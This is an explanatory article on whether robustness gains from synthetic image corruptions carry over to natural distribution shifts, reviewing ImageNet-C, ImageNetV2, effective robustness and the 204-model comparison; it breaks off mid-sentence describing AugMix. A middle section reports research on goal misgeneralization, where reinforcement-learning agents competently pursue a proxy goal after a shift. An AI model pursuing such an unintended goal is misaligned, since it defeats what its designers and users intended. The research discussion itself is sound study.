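# Whether robustness gains on synthetic shifts transfer to natural distribution shifts

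## What synthetic and natural shifts are, and how robustness is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it is later tested or used on. It usually lowers accuracy. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, mentions classifiers for diabetic eye disease that were tuned in a laboratory and did worse when health workers in Thailand used them in the field. Researchers often study the problem with shifts they create themselves. They add noise or simulated fog to ordinary test photos, then look for changes to a model's training or architecture (robustness interventions) that recover the lost accuracy. These interventions may not help with unaltered photos from a new camera, country or year. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from image classification, and most of that from one dataset.

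### ImageNet and two tests built from it

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million photos, sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Work on robustness mostly uses a subset of 1,000 categories and roughly 1.2 million images from an annual competition that began in 2010 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). "A model trained on ImageNet" normally means one trained on the 2012 edition of that subset (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021).

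A classifier uses a photo's pixels to compute a score for each of the 1,000 categories, then answers with the highest-scoring one. Its standard accuracy is the share of photos it labels correctly in the ordinary test set, which contains unaltered photos that were not in the training set. The competition used a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring categories. By that measure, the winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. All of these scores come from photos gathered in the same way as the training photos.

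*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. It calls a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, which differ from the training data in how, where or when they were collected, or in style.

ImageNet-C is a synthetic test introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying fifteen algorithms to ImageNet's validation photos, which usually serve as its test set. The algorithms add noise, blur, weather, or digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each comes in five strengths, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. The underlying photos and labels stay the same, so any drop in accuracy is caused by the corruption.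 Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the fifteen corruptions because they want to measure how a model handles corruptions that are new to it. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses ImageNet-C, leaves out the strongest setting, severity 5, because the damage often hides the object.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested a natural shift by collecting 10,000 new, unaltered photos, repeating the procedure that had produced ImageNet's own test set. The photos came from the same site, Flickr, and were uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, picked out the photos that showed a given category, following instructions closely matched to the original ones. The new set, ImageNetV2, should have been about as hard as the original, but accuracy on it was 11 to 14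 points lower across a wide range of models. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 photos, random variation in which photos were sampled accounts for about one point at most.

Researchers know exactly what changed in ImageNet-C images, but not how often such changes occur in practice. Recht and colleagues point out, for example, that ImageNet itself contains few photos of falling snow. ImageNetV2 uses real photos, but it is unclear which of their properties cause models to make mistakes.

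Part of the accuracy drop turned out to be a statistical artifact. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the old and new photos by their selection frequency, the share of workers who picked a photo as a correct example of its category. But they had only about ten workers per photo, so a mediocre photo from the large Flickr pool could get a high score by luck. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed each photo to 40 workers and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimate that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remain unexplained. The bias matters a lot for claims about how far accuracy falls on new data, but probably less for comparisons between models, since they were all tested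 on the same photos.

### Why the border is blurred

Synthetic and natural shifts are defined by how the images were produced, which makes the distinction fairly sharp. It is much less sharp when tests are classified by the kind of difficulty they contain.

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose their corruptions because they occur in real photos. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur appears when the camera moves, and brightness varies with the time of day. Researchers can therefore collect real counterparts of synthetic corruptions, and Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues did so for blur, using 1,000 blurry photos from Flickr. They reject the idea of a fundamental divide between synthetic tests and real shifts. They also object that existing natural test sets change several things at once (camera, place, time) without recording which, which makes failures hard to interpret.

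Natural test sets also depend heavily on human choices. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of their new test set from a single pool of correctly labelled Flickr photos, varying only the rule for selecting them. Matching the original selection frequencies gave an average accuracy drop of 11.8 points. Sampling from photos that at least 70% of workers had picked gave a drop of 3.2 points, and taking the most-picked photos gave a gain of 2.1. The selection rule alone changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the full range among the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. ImageNet-A is a more extreme case, because its makers gathered unmodified photos and kept only those that one network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues count it as a natural shift but put it in its own category.

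"Natural" means only that nobody edited the pixels, so the mix of photos may not resemble the photos a model will be given in use.

### Why accuracy under shift misleads

Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under a shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate under the shift, so someone who only wants the most correct answers there should choose B. But B's accuracy fell by 14 points and A's by only 5, so Taori and colleagues, who give this example, would call A more robust. The distinction matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a technique makes models robust, because a technique that makes a model better at everything will also raise its score on shifted photos.

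The main ImageNet-C score adds up a model's errors over the five strengths of a corruption, divides by AlexNet's errors on the same images, and averages over the fifteen corruptions, so AlexNet gets 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 gets 76.7, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean photos, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions added, they found that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to the ResNet family, and had if anything declined.

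The drop in accuracy is still an imperfect measure of robustness, because among ordinary models it depends on standard accuracy. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images. The most accurate model lost 2.9 points and the least accurate lost 12.5, but both lie close to a single straight line relating original to new accuracy across all the models. Measuring robustness by the drop would make the most accurate model look more robust than the least accurate, although it mostly followed the trend.

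Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with the trend itself. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the standard accuracy of a model $f$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy under the shift. Let $\beta(x)$ be the accuracy under the shift that one would expect of an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. The *effective robustness* of $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

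An ordinary model has a $\rho$ of about zero, however accurate it is.

The function $\beta$ comes from data. Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models, which had learned only from the usual ImageNet training set and had no robustness intervention, and plotted each one's accuracy under the shift against its standard accuracy. They drew both axes on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $x$ with $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Going from 50% to 51% barely changes the odds, while going from 98% to 99% doubles them, so the scale gives more room to gains near the top, where each point is harder to win. On these axes the standard models fall near a straight line, and an ordinary linear regression finds it. Translated back into accuracies, the line is

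$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(x) + b),$$

where expit undoes the logit and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted slope and intercept. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it out in this form.

An invented baseline with $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$ illustrates the effect on models A and B. With these values, the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right.

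- Model A has standard accuracy 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Half of that is 2 to 1, so $\beta(0.80)$ is 66.7%. A scored 75%, and its effective robustness is +8.3 points.
- Model B has standard accuracy 90%, odds of 9 to 1. Half of that is 4.5 to 1, so $\beta(0.90)$ is 81.8%. B scored 76%, and its effective robustness is −5.8 points.

B is the more accurate model under the shift, but it is less accurate than we would expect from an ordinary model that matched it on unshifted data. This result depends on the baseline. If the invented shift cut the odds of a correct answer to a third, the expected accuracies would be 57.1% and 75%, and B's effective robustness would be +1.0. Effective robustness is always relative to a particular set of ordinary models and a particular shift.

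A positive $\rho$ can also hide a bad trade. An intervention might lift a model above the trend line while lowering its accuracy on both tests, and nobody would want that model. So Taori and colleagues add a second quantity, *relative robustness*. If $f'$ is the model $f$ with an intervention, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

The table applies two imaginary interventions to one imaginary model, again with the baseline that halves the odds.

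| Model (all figures invented) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under shift | $\beta$ | $\rho$ in points | $\tau$ in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | – |
| With a generally better training recipe | 90% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0 | about +15 |
| With training on noisy photos | 75% | 63% | 60% | +3 | about −4 |

The better recipe greatly improves accuracy under the shift but gives no effective robustness, because its higher standard accuracy predicts the whole gain. Noise training gives effective robustness but no large accuracy gain under the shift. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful intervention should both improve accuracy under the shift and give positive effective robustness.

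This method depends on the trend line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between accuracy with and without a shift for a wide range of models and datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photos. The exceptions included some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10. Where the correlation is weak, a deviation from the line means little. The choice of standard test also matters when models were trained on different data. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of images with captions. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models did when the test set was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to look more robust when the standard test differs somewhat from its training data, because its standard accuracy is then lower and the line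 predicts lower accuracy under shift.

### Three questions that often run together

People who ask whether synthetic tests "work" may have any of three things in mind.

One question is whether the models that do best on a synthetic shift also do best on natural ones. Answering it requires measuring correlation across many models, and the answer matters to someone choosing between trained models. Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24) between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

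Another question is whether a gain transfers, so that when an intervention raises the synthetic score, the natural score rises too. Gains may not transfer even if the two tests rank models similarly. Taori and colleagues noticed that robustness to certain corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, tracked robustness on natural shifts somewhat better than robustness to other corruptions did. But models trained on brightness changes or blur showed no substantial effective robustness on those natural shifts, so this training did not supply whatever made some models good at both. Conversely, an intervention could add three points to every model's score on both tests even if the tests ranked the models very differently.

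The remaining question is whether a test shows how often the model will fail in use. The original ImageNet test was a good guide to which model was better, since models ranked in almost the same order on the new photos in ImageNetV2, but its accuracy figures were more than ten points too high for those photos. ImageNet-C's summary score is hard to interpret as a failure rate because it gives all fifteen corruptions equal weight, even though cameras encounter frosted glass less often than changes in brightness. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how often each condition occurs in the intended use.

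How well a test ranks models or estimates their failure rates is a question of its predictive validity, meaning how well its results predict results on another test or in use. The claim that a robustness gain transfers is a causal claim about an intervention, so testing it requires comparing a model with and without that intervention.

### The same questions about agents

An agent is a program that chooses actions, and in reinforcement learning it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, because that goal earned the same reward in training as the intended one. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes this unintended goal, the *proxy goal*, as something that correlates with the intended objective during training but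 not afterwards. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that always found a coin in the same place may still make its way there skilfully once the coin is somewhere else. If it only blundered about, the failure would be one of capability, a distinction that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also draws. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) covers learning systems of any kind and requires that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. It doesn't require an inner "desire", only behaviour that fits the wrong goal and does not fit the right one.

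The image experiments are relevant to goal misgeneralization because it has a similar cause. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) names distribution shift as the mechanism behind it, and the 2021 paper with the coin example likens it to classifiers that rely on unreliable features of their inputs. The tests are also similar, since moving the coin by hand changes a game roughly as Hendrycks and Dietterich changed photos. A training method that makes agents follow the moved coin may or may not help with a proxy goal that nobody thought to test for. The same questions about ranking, transfer and failure rates apply.

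These measures are harder to apply to goal misgeneralization. Effective robustness needs a standard score that predicts the score under shift. If the proxy goal and the intended goal earn the same reward in training, two agents with identical training scores can behave in opposite ways once the goals diverge, but a line fitted to training scores will predict the same score for both. Greater competence may not prevent goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased estimate of reward. Improving the environment model makes ordinary mistakes rarer but can make misgeneralization worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

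## The 2020 comparison of 204 ImageNet models

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some synthetic and some natural. By their count, the testbed was about 100 times larger than earlier ones. Previous work had mostly studied the two kinds of shift separately. They asked whether existing robustness interventions help on real photos, and whether a model's robustness to synthetic shifts predicts its robustness to natural ones.

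### The models and the tests

Of the 204 models, 78 are standard models that provide the baseline for effective robustness. Another 86 use a robustness intervention, such as training on noisy, rotated or restyled photos. Another 30 were trained on more data than the usual 1.2 million photos, in the largest case about a billion Instagram images. A few others were trained on only part of ImageNet.

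Most of the 213 conditions are synthetic, including the ImageNet-C corruptions and a few others, such as greyscale. Most corruptions come in two versions, one from the published ImageNet-C files and one that the researchers recomputed, because saving an altered photo as a JPEG changes it again, which can noticeably affect accuracy.

The synthetic tests also include adversarial attacks, which make very small changes to a photo, chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible. Each attack computes how the error responds to each pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this 100 times while keeping the total change under a limit. One of the four attacks can change each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 255. The attacks are slow to compute, so most models were tested against them on only a tenth of the test photos.

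There are seven natural tests, in three groups.

- Four are *dataset shifts*, meaning new photos from another source. They are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (photos that paid volunteers took of objects in unusual poses and cluttered rooms), and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, the second of which comes from YouTube.
- Two are *consistency shifts*. They use the same two video collections but score them more strictly: a model gets credit for a frame only if it also labels the similar frames around it correctly, up to 20 of them.
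- One is *adversarially filtered*: ImageNet-A, the collection of unedited photos that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

When Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against standard accuracy, the points bent sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% because ImageNet-A has 200 categories. Above the bend, each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Filtering a test against one model, as ImageNet-A was filtered against ResNet-50, therefore seems to make it very hard for that model and weaker ones, but later models quickly do well on it. Taori and colleagues mention a similar case in language, an adversarially filtered test of commonsense inference called Swag. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Because a single line doesn't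 fit the ImageNet-A results, Taori and colleagues fitted the baseline separately on each side of the bend. Robustness interventions made little difference on ImageNet-A.

### Corruption scores and natural shifts

Some interventions worked very well on synthetic shifts. Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four of the ImageNet-C corruptions (Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression). Its accuracy averaged 51.8% across all corruptions, compared with 42.1% for the same network without that training. Its effective robustness was 13.3 points on ImageNet-C but 0.05 points on ImageNetV2. Its standard accuracy also fell from 76.1% to 72.7%, which implies that it was roughly 3.5 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than the network without corruption training.

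Robustness gains often failed to transfer even from one corruption to another. Most of the networks that Taori and colleagues trained on corrupted photos became robust only to the corruptions used in their training. It would therefore have been surprising if this training had helped with ordinary photos from a different source.

Across all models except the standard ones, the correlation between robustness to synthetic shifts and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was $r = 0.24$ for corruptions and $r = -0.05$ for adversarial attacks. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in effective robustness that a linear relationship accounts for, which is about 6% for corruption robustness and about 0.25% for robustness to attacks.

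These widely quoted figures cover only ImageNetV2. Results on the other natural tests are more mixed. The table shows correlations from a second calculation in the appendix, which used effective robustness for both synthetic and natural shifts and gave slightly different values for ImageNetV2.

| Natural test | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
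| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, with neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Across the 204 models, robustness to synthetic shifts explains almost none of the variation in robustness to natural shifts on still photos. On video frames, robustness to corruptions explains between 25% and 42% of that variation, and robustness to adversarial attacks explains up to 71%.

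At a NeurIPS reviewer's request, Taori and colleagues checked whether any single corruption predicted natural robustness better than the average of them all. They correlated each synthetic test with each natural one and found no synthetic test that predicted all the natural ones well. Brightness was the best predictor for ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.56, but its correlation with the consistency shifts was only 0.15 to 0.22. Robustness to contrast changes correlated weakly but positively with ImageNetV2 (0.26) and negatively with the consistency shifts (about −0.6). Gaussian noise had almost no correlation with ImageNetV2 (0.08) but a correlation of 0.71 with one of the consistency shifts.

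The 0.56 correlation for brightness is somewhat doubtful. It comes from the published ImageNet-C files, and it fell to 0.34 when the researchers computed the brightness change afresh. The table also has more than forty synthetic measures, so the highest correlation among them will be partly due to chance.

Pooling very different models could also hide a stronger correlation among similar ones. Robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, had a correlation with corruption robustness of 0.35 across all the non-standard models but 0.76 among interventions other than adversarial training.

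Taori and colleagues also explain why earlier work had sometimes reported much stronger links between synthetic and natural robustness. Gu and colleagues (2019) had found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on video and accuracy under colour changes such as brightness and saturation. That analysis did not fully control for standard accuracy, and a generally better model will do better on both. With the control, the correlations were between about 0.1 and 0.5. Training on saturation changes cut the loss of accuracy under saturation from 12 points to 1, but cut the loss on neighbouring video frames only from 19 points to 18.

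### Where training on corruptions did help

Some corruption training improved robustness on single frames from YTBB-Robust. The table lists the ResNet-50 variants that Taori and colleagues single out. Both measures are positive for each variant, so each was more accurate on the YouTube frames than the ordinary ResNet-50 and also more accurate than the baseline expected from its standard accuracy.

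| Training on | Effective robustness (points) | Relative robustness (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | +4.8 | +5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Pixelation | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| Greyscale | +6.9 | +1.8 |

The second row shows the same network that gained nothing on ImageNetV2, so the intervention transferred to only one of two natural shifts from the same group.

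Taori and colleagues don't explain the difference. A plausible guess is that YouTube frames have been heavily compressed, which JPEG and pixelation training imitate, while the photos in ImageNetV2 come from the same site as ImageNet's and have no such damage. Blur is a less likely explanation, because the video tests exclude very blurry sequences. If the guess is right, a synthetic shift helps to the extent that it resembles something in the real data. But the gains did not appear consistently across the natural shifts.

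### Adversarial training on video

Adversarial training means training a model on photos that an attack has altered to fool it. It makes models much harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary photos. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the testbed classifies 62.4% of ordinary photos correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. Under attack, it scores about 60% and the standard version about 21%.

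The adversarially trained models did well on the consistency shifts by one measure, effective robustness, which averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes some sense, since neighbouring video frames differ by small changes and adversarial training trains a model to keep the same prediction when an image changes slightly.

Relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. Adversarial training had lowered these models' standard accuracy so much that they labelled fewer frame sequences correctly than the same networks trained without it. They beat the baseline only because it is low for models with such low standard accuracy.

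The highest correlation in the comparison is 0.84, between robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. A high correlation with a natural shift can therefore occur even when nobody should use the intervention there. The result also depends on the starting network. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how to choose the baseline for relative robustness when the intervention is itself a new architecture, which leaves no original network to compare it with.

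### More data

Training on more data was the main exception to the negative results, but its effect on ImageNetV2 was small. The best case Taori and colleagues report is an EfficientNet-L2 trained with NoisyStudent, in which one model labelled 300 million unlabelled images and a second model learned from those labels. Its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points expected for a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

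Training on more data did not always improve effective robustness. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million labelled images from Google's internal JFT collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 of ImageNet's categories had +2.1 points, the highest value in the published list, although its standard accuracy was an unremarkable 76.2%.

Taori and colleagues then varied the amount of data directly, training networks on a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of ImageNet's training photos. The smallest set had around 40,000 photos. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. They also varied the number of categories, training on 500, 250 and 125 of the 1,000 and testing every network on the same 125. This too changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

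So training on fewer photos of the same kind moves a model down the line. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the quantity of data produces robustness, and Taori and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gains from larger datasets. The gains may come from more diverse photos, which the experiment didn't test because every subset was a random sample of one source. Or extra data may only start to help once standard accuracy is nearly saturated, and subsets of ImageNet are too small to reach that point. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because under either one robustness wouldn't change below ImageNet's full size.

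### How the claim changed

The first version of the paper by Taori and colleagues, dated 1 July 2020, covered 196 models and 211 conditions. Its abstract reported "little to no transfer of robustness from current synthetic to natural distribution shift". The 14 September version covered 204 models and 213 conditions, and its abstract changed this to "often little to no transfer". The July abstract said larger datasets offered "small gains" in some cases. The September abstract says "larger and more diverse datasets" increase robustness in multiple cases but remain far from closing the gaps.

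In between, the researchers had added ImageNet-R to the testbed, and some interventions did improve robustness on it. A NeurIPS reviewer thanked them for including the dataset "even though it doesn't make the story easier".

The experiments support a narrower claim than the common summary that synthetic robustness doesn't transfer. That summary is close to the idea of a fundamental divide between synthetic and natural shifts, which Hendrycks and colleagues reject.

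The results concern interventions available in 2020 and tested on ImageNet. The correlation of 0.24 is with an average over many corruptions, and Taori and colleagues say a specific synthetic shift might still predict a specific natural one. They chose the seven natural shifts because earlier work had used them extensively (members of the team had built several of them), and none of the seven isolates a condition such as night or fog. One reviewer complained that the paper sometimes read as if it covered all natural shifts. Another thought ImageNet was too well curated for this study and wanted more varied datasets. In a closing statement, Taori and colleagues warn against using their results to argue for stopping research on corruptions or adversarial examples, since attacks are a security problem whether or not they resemble anything natural.

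### How much was there to predict on ImageNetV2?

Among the standard models, a line fitted to standard accuracy and ImageNetV2 accuracy has an $r^2$ of 1.00 to two decimal places, so at most half a percent of the variation is unexplained. The close fit makes the line a convenient baseline, but it leaves almost no variation for scores on synthetic shifts to explain.

The other models also stay close to the line. In the published list, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 runs from −1.35 to +2.1 points across all kinds of models. Among models with a robustness intervention, it runs from about −1.2 to +1.5. Most of the highest values in this group belong to models that had a large loss of standard accuracy, such as a ResNet-50 trained on motion blur (67.5% standard accuracy, against 76.1% without that training).

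Some of that small spread is due to chance. A model's score on 10,000 photos has a standard error of a little under half a point. The error in comparisons between models is smaller, because they are all tested on the same photos, but it still matters when the differences are this small. Noise in either of two measurements pulls the correlation between them toward zero. If half of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 were noise, even a perfect predictor of the real differences would reach a correlation of only about 0.7.

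The correlation of 0.24 is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks, because it would be low either if synthetic robustness were irrelevant to natural robustness or if the models differed too little on ImageNetV2 for a relationship to show up. The more direct evidence is that dozens of interventions left the models within a point or two of the line, even though some produced gains of more than ten points on corruptions.

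Another possibility is that ImageNetV2 contains little for an intervention to fix. Engstrom and colleagues had traced most of the drop to new photos that people recognise less readily as examples of their category. They reached their corrected figure of 3.6 points in three steps. First, they used their new measurements to reweight the ImageNetV2 photos so that the share of workers who recognised them matched the original test set. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average and cut the gap from 11.7 to 5.7. But the new measurements were also noisy, so a milder form of the same bias remained. A standard statistical correction, which estimates the bias by leaving out one worker at a time, cut the gap to 4.6. Finally, they modelled the true recognisability of the photos, which cut it to 3.6.

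Two checks support the diagnosis. When Engstrom and colleagues rebuilt the dataset using five of the original workers' judgements per photo instead of ten, which makes the matching noisier, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if the explanation is right. They also found signs of the bias in the data originally collected for ImageNetV2, so a change in the workers or their pay can't account for all of it. They think other biases they did not model, such as some workers being more willing than others to accept any photo, might explain more of the remaining gap.

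After the correction, ImageNetV2 accuracy still rises linearly with standard accuracy, but the slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). The original slope suggested that the gap between the two accuracies was smaller for better models. The corrected slope gives no evidence of this, and all models would then have roughly the same gap of three or four points.

Training on noise or blur would not obviously help a model classify a photo that people themselves find a doubtful example of its category, so the failure of such training on ImageNetV2 may reveal little about real changes of camera or place. The gain from extra data also looks less trivial against the smaller gap. NoisyStudent's gain of 1.1 points is 13% of the expected 8.6-point drop, but would be around 30% of a 3.6-point gap, assuming the gain survives the correction.

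A NeurIPS reviewer called this the paper's main weakness, but noted that Engstrom and colleagues had published only a week before the abstract deadline. After the researchers pointed to further work on ImageNetV2, the reviewer softened the objection but still wanted ObjectNet as the main example. ObjectNet supports the conclusion about corruptions at least as strongly, since the correlation there is practically zero. But ObjectNet mainly tests odd poses and clutter, and it isn't clear why training on noise should help a model recognise a chair lying on its side. Together, the two tests show that gains on corruptions don't transfer to unrelated difficulties. Of the seven dataset shifts, only those based on video frames may have contained anything like the corruptions, and some of the gains did transfer to them.

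### Other comparisons, and where the line breaks

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time, using 39 models and 23 measures of robustness. To find out what these measures show about a model beyond its ImageNet accuracy, they trained a simple classifier to guess which of 12 groups, defined by training method, a model belonged to. The classifier first used ImageNet accuracy alone, and then one or two robustness measures were added. Most measures improved the guesses very little. Those based on other datasets or on video helped most, and those derived from ImageNet, such as ImageNet-C, helped least. All the measures ranked the models in much the same order.

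This agreement is useful but partial, because Djolonga and colleagues measured how well a score separates kinds of model, not whether an intervention's gain carries over. They also caution that the answer depends on which models they included, and 39 models in 12 groups is a small sample.

The study also compared models' robustness with their ability to learn a new visual task from 1,000 labelled examples. Across models, average robustness and success on 19 such tasks correlated at 0.73. ImageNet accuracy again explained most of this relationship, since the correlation fell to 0.12 after controlling for it.

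Djolonga and colleagues sound much more optimistic about scale than Taori and colleagues. When Djolonga's team trained a large network on 13 million images instead of 1 million and for ten times as many steps, its errors on the shifted test sets fell by 20 to 30%. A larger network made 5 to 20% fewer errors than a ResNet-50 trained the same way. Gains were smallest on the YouTube frames. The team also built a synthetic test that varies the size, position and rotation of objects. Larger models trained on more data were less sensitive to all three, so synthetic and natural results improved together.

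Much of the difference arises because one group counted all errors under the shift and the other measured effective robustness. The testbed of Taori and colleagues contains five networks from BiT, a family of models pre-trained on the same 13-million-image version of ImageNet. All five have negative effective robustness on ImageNetV2, between −0.3 and −1.35 points, meaning they lose slightly more accuracy there than their standard accuracy predicts. They would still suit someone who wants the most correct answers, since the best of them has a standard accuracy of 85.2%.

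Miller and colleagues examined the straight line on which all of these calculations depend. They found it in ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photos, and also in a synthetic task of estimating the orientation of household objects. It held across architectures, training settings, training lengths and training set sizes. The result for training set size agrees with the subsampling experiments, in which networks trained on less data were less accurate but stayed on the line.

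Models followed the line less closely on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting cancer, as well as on some corruptions of CIFAR-10, so the exceptions include a natural shift of practical importance. Miller and colleagues propose an explanation that treats each category as a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, where how closely models follow the line depends on how the shift changes the cloud's spread in different directions. Roughly, if the spread keeps its shape, models that were better before the shift stay better after it. If the shift adds variation in directions that some models rely on and others ignore, two models of equal standard accuracy can differ widely in accuracy after the shift.

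In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features (parts of the input irrelevant to the right answer) can be enough to break the correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift, and can even reverse it. They proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift in these conditions. Shortcuts in the training data can have the same effect, because a model that relies on an easy cue tends to neglect the more complicated features that determine the answer. On such data, a researcher who assumed the usual positive correlation would credit an intervention with effective robustness merely for lowering standard accuracy.

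## Art renditions, real blur, storefronts and clothing photos

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion than Taori and colleagues. They built four natural test sets and found that training on artificially altered photos clearly helped on art renditions and blurry photos but did little on storefronts and clothing.

### The four test sets

ImageNet-R (R for renditions) contains 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photos, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen few such pictures. ImageNet-R's creators searched mainly on Flickr, with phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers selected the pictures that showed the right object, and graduate students then removed those with wrong or multiple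 labels. The creators preferred categories that people often draw or model, such as strawberries, which were easier to find than radiators. They didn't use all 1,000 categories because they wanted a wrong answer to be an obvious mistake, and because workers would have had to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from drawings of Norfolk terriers.

Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 Flickr photos from 100 ImageNet categories, found by searching for each category name plus "blurry". It is meant as a real counterpart to the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C.

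The other two sets come with their own training photos, so models learn a new task instead of ImageNet's. In StreetView StoreFronts, models classify shop fronts cropped from Google StreetView into 20 types of business. Machine-learning models and human annotators derived the labels from the matching Google Maps listings. The 200,000 training photos were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes only one of these attributes, using photos from an older camera, from 2017, from 2018 or from France.

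DeepFashion Remixed does the same with clothing. Its 48,000 training photos show garments of medium size in the frame, partly hidden, from the side or back, without zoom. Each of its eight test sets changes one of these attributes. A photo can show several garments, so the score is mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks the garments in the photo above absent ones.

The team had criticized earlier natural test sets for changing camera, place and time together. This design varies them separately, so if accuracy falls on the French photos, the country is the likely cause.

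### How AugMix and DeepAugment alter photos

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training photos while keeping their labels. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method.

1. Draw one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the photo, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels. Apply them one after another, which makes a "chain".
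2. Do this three times from the original photo, and average the three results with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that sum to 1.
3. Blend that average with the original photo in a random proportion $m$:

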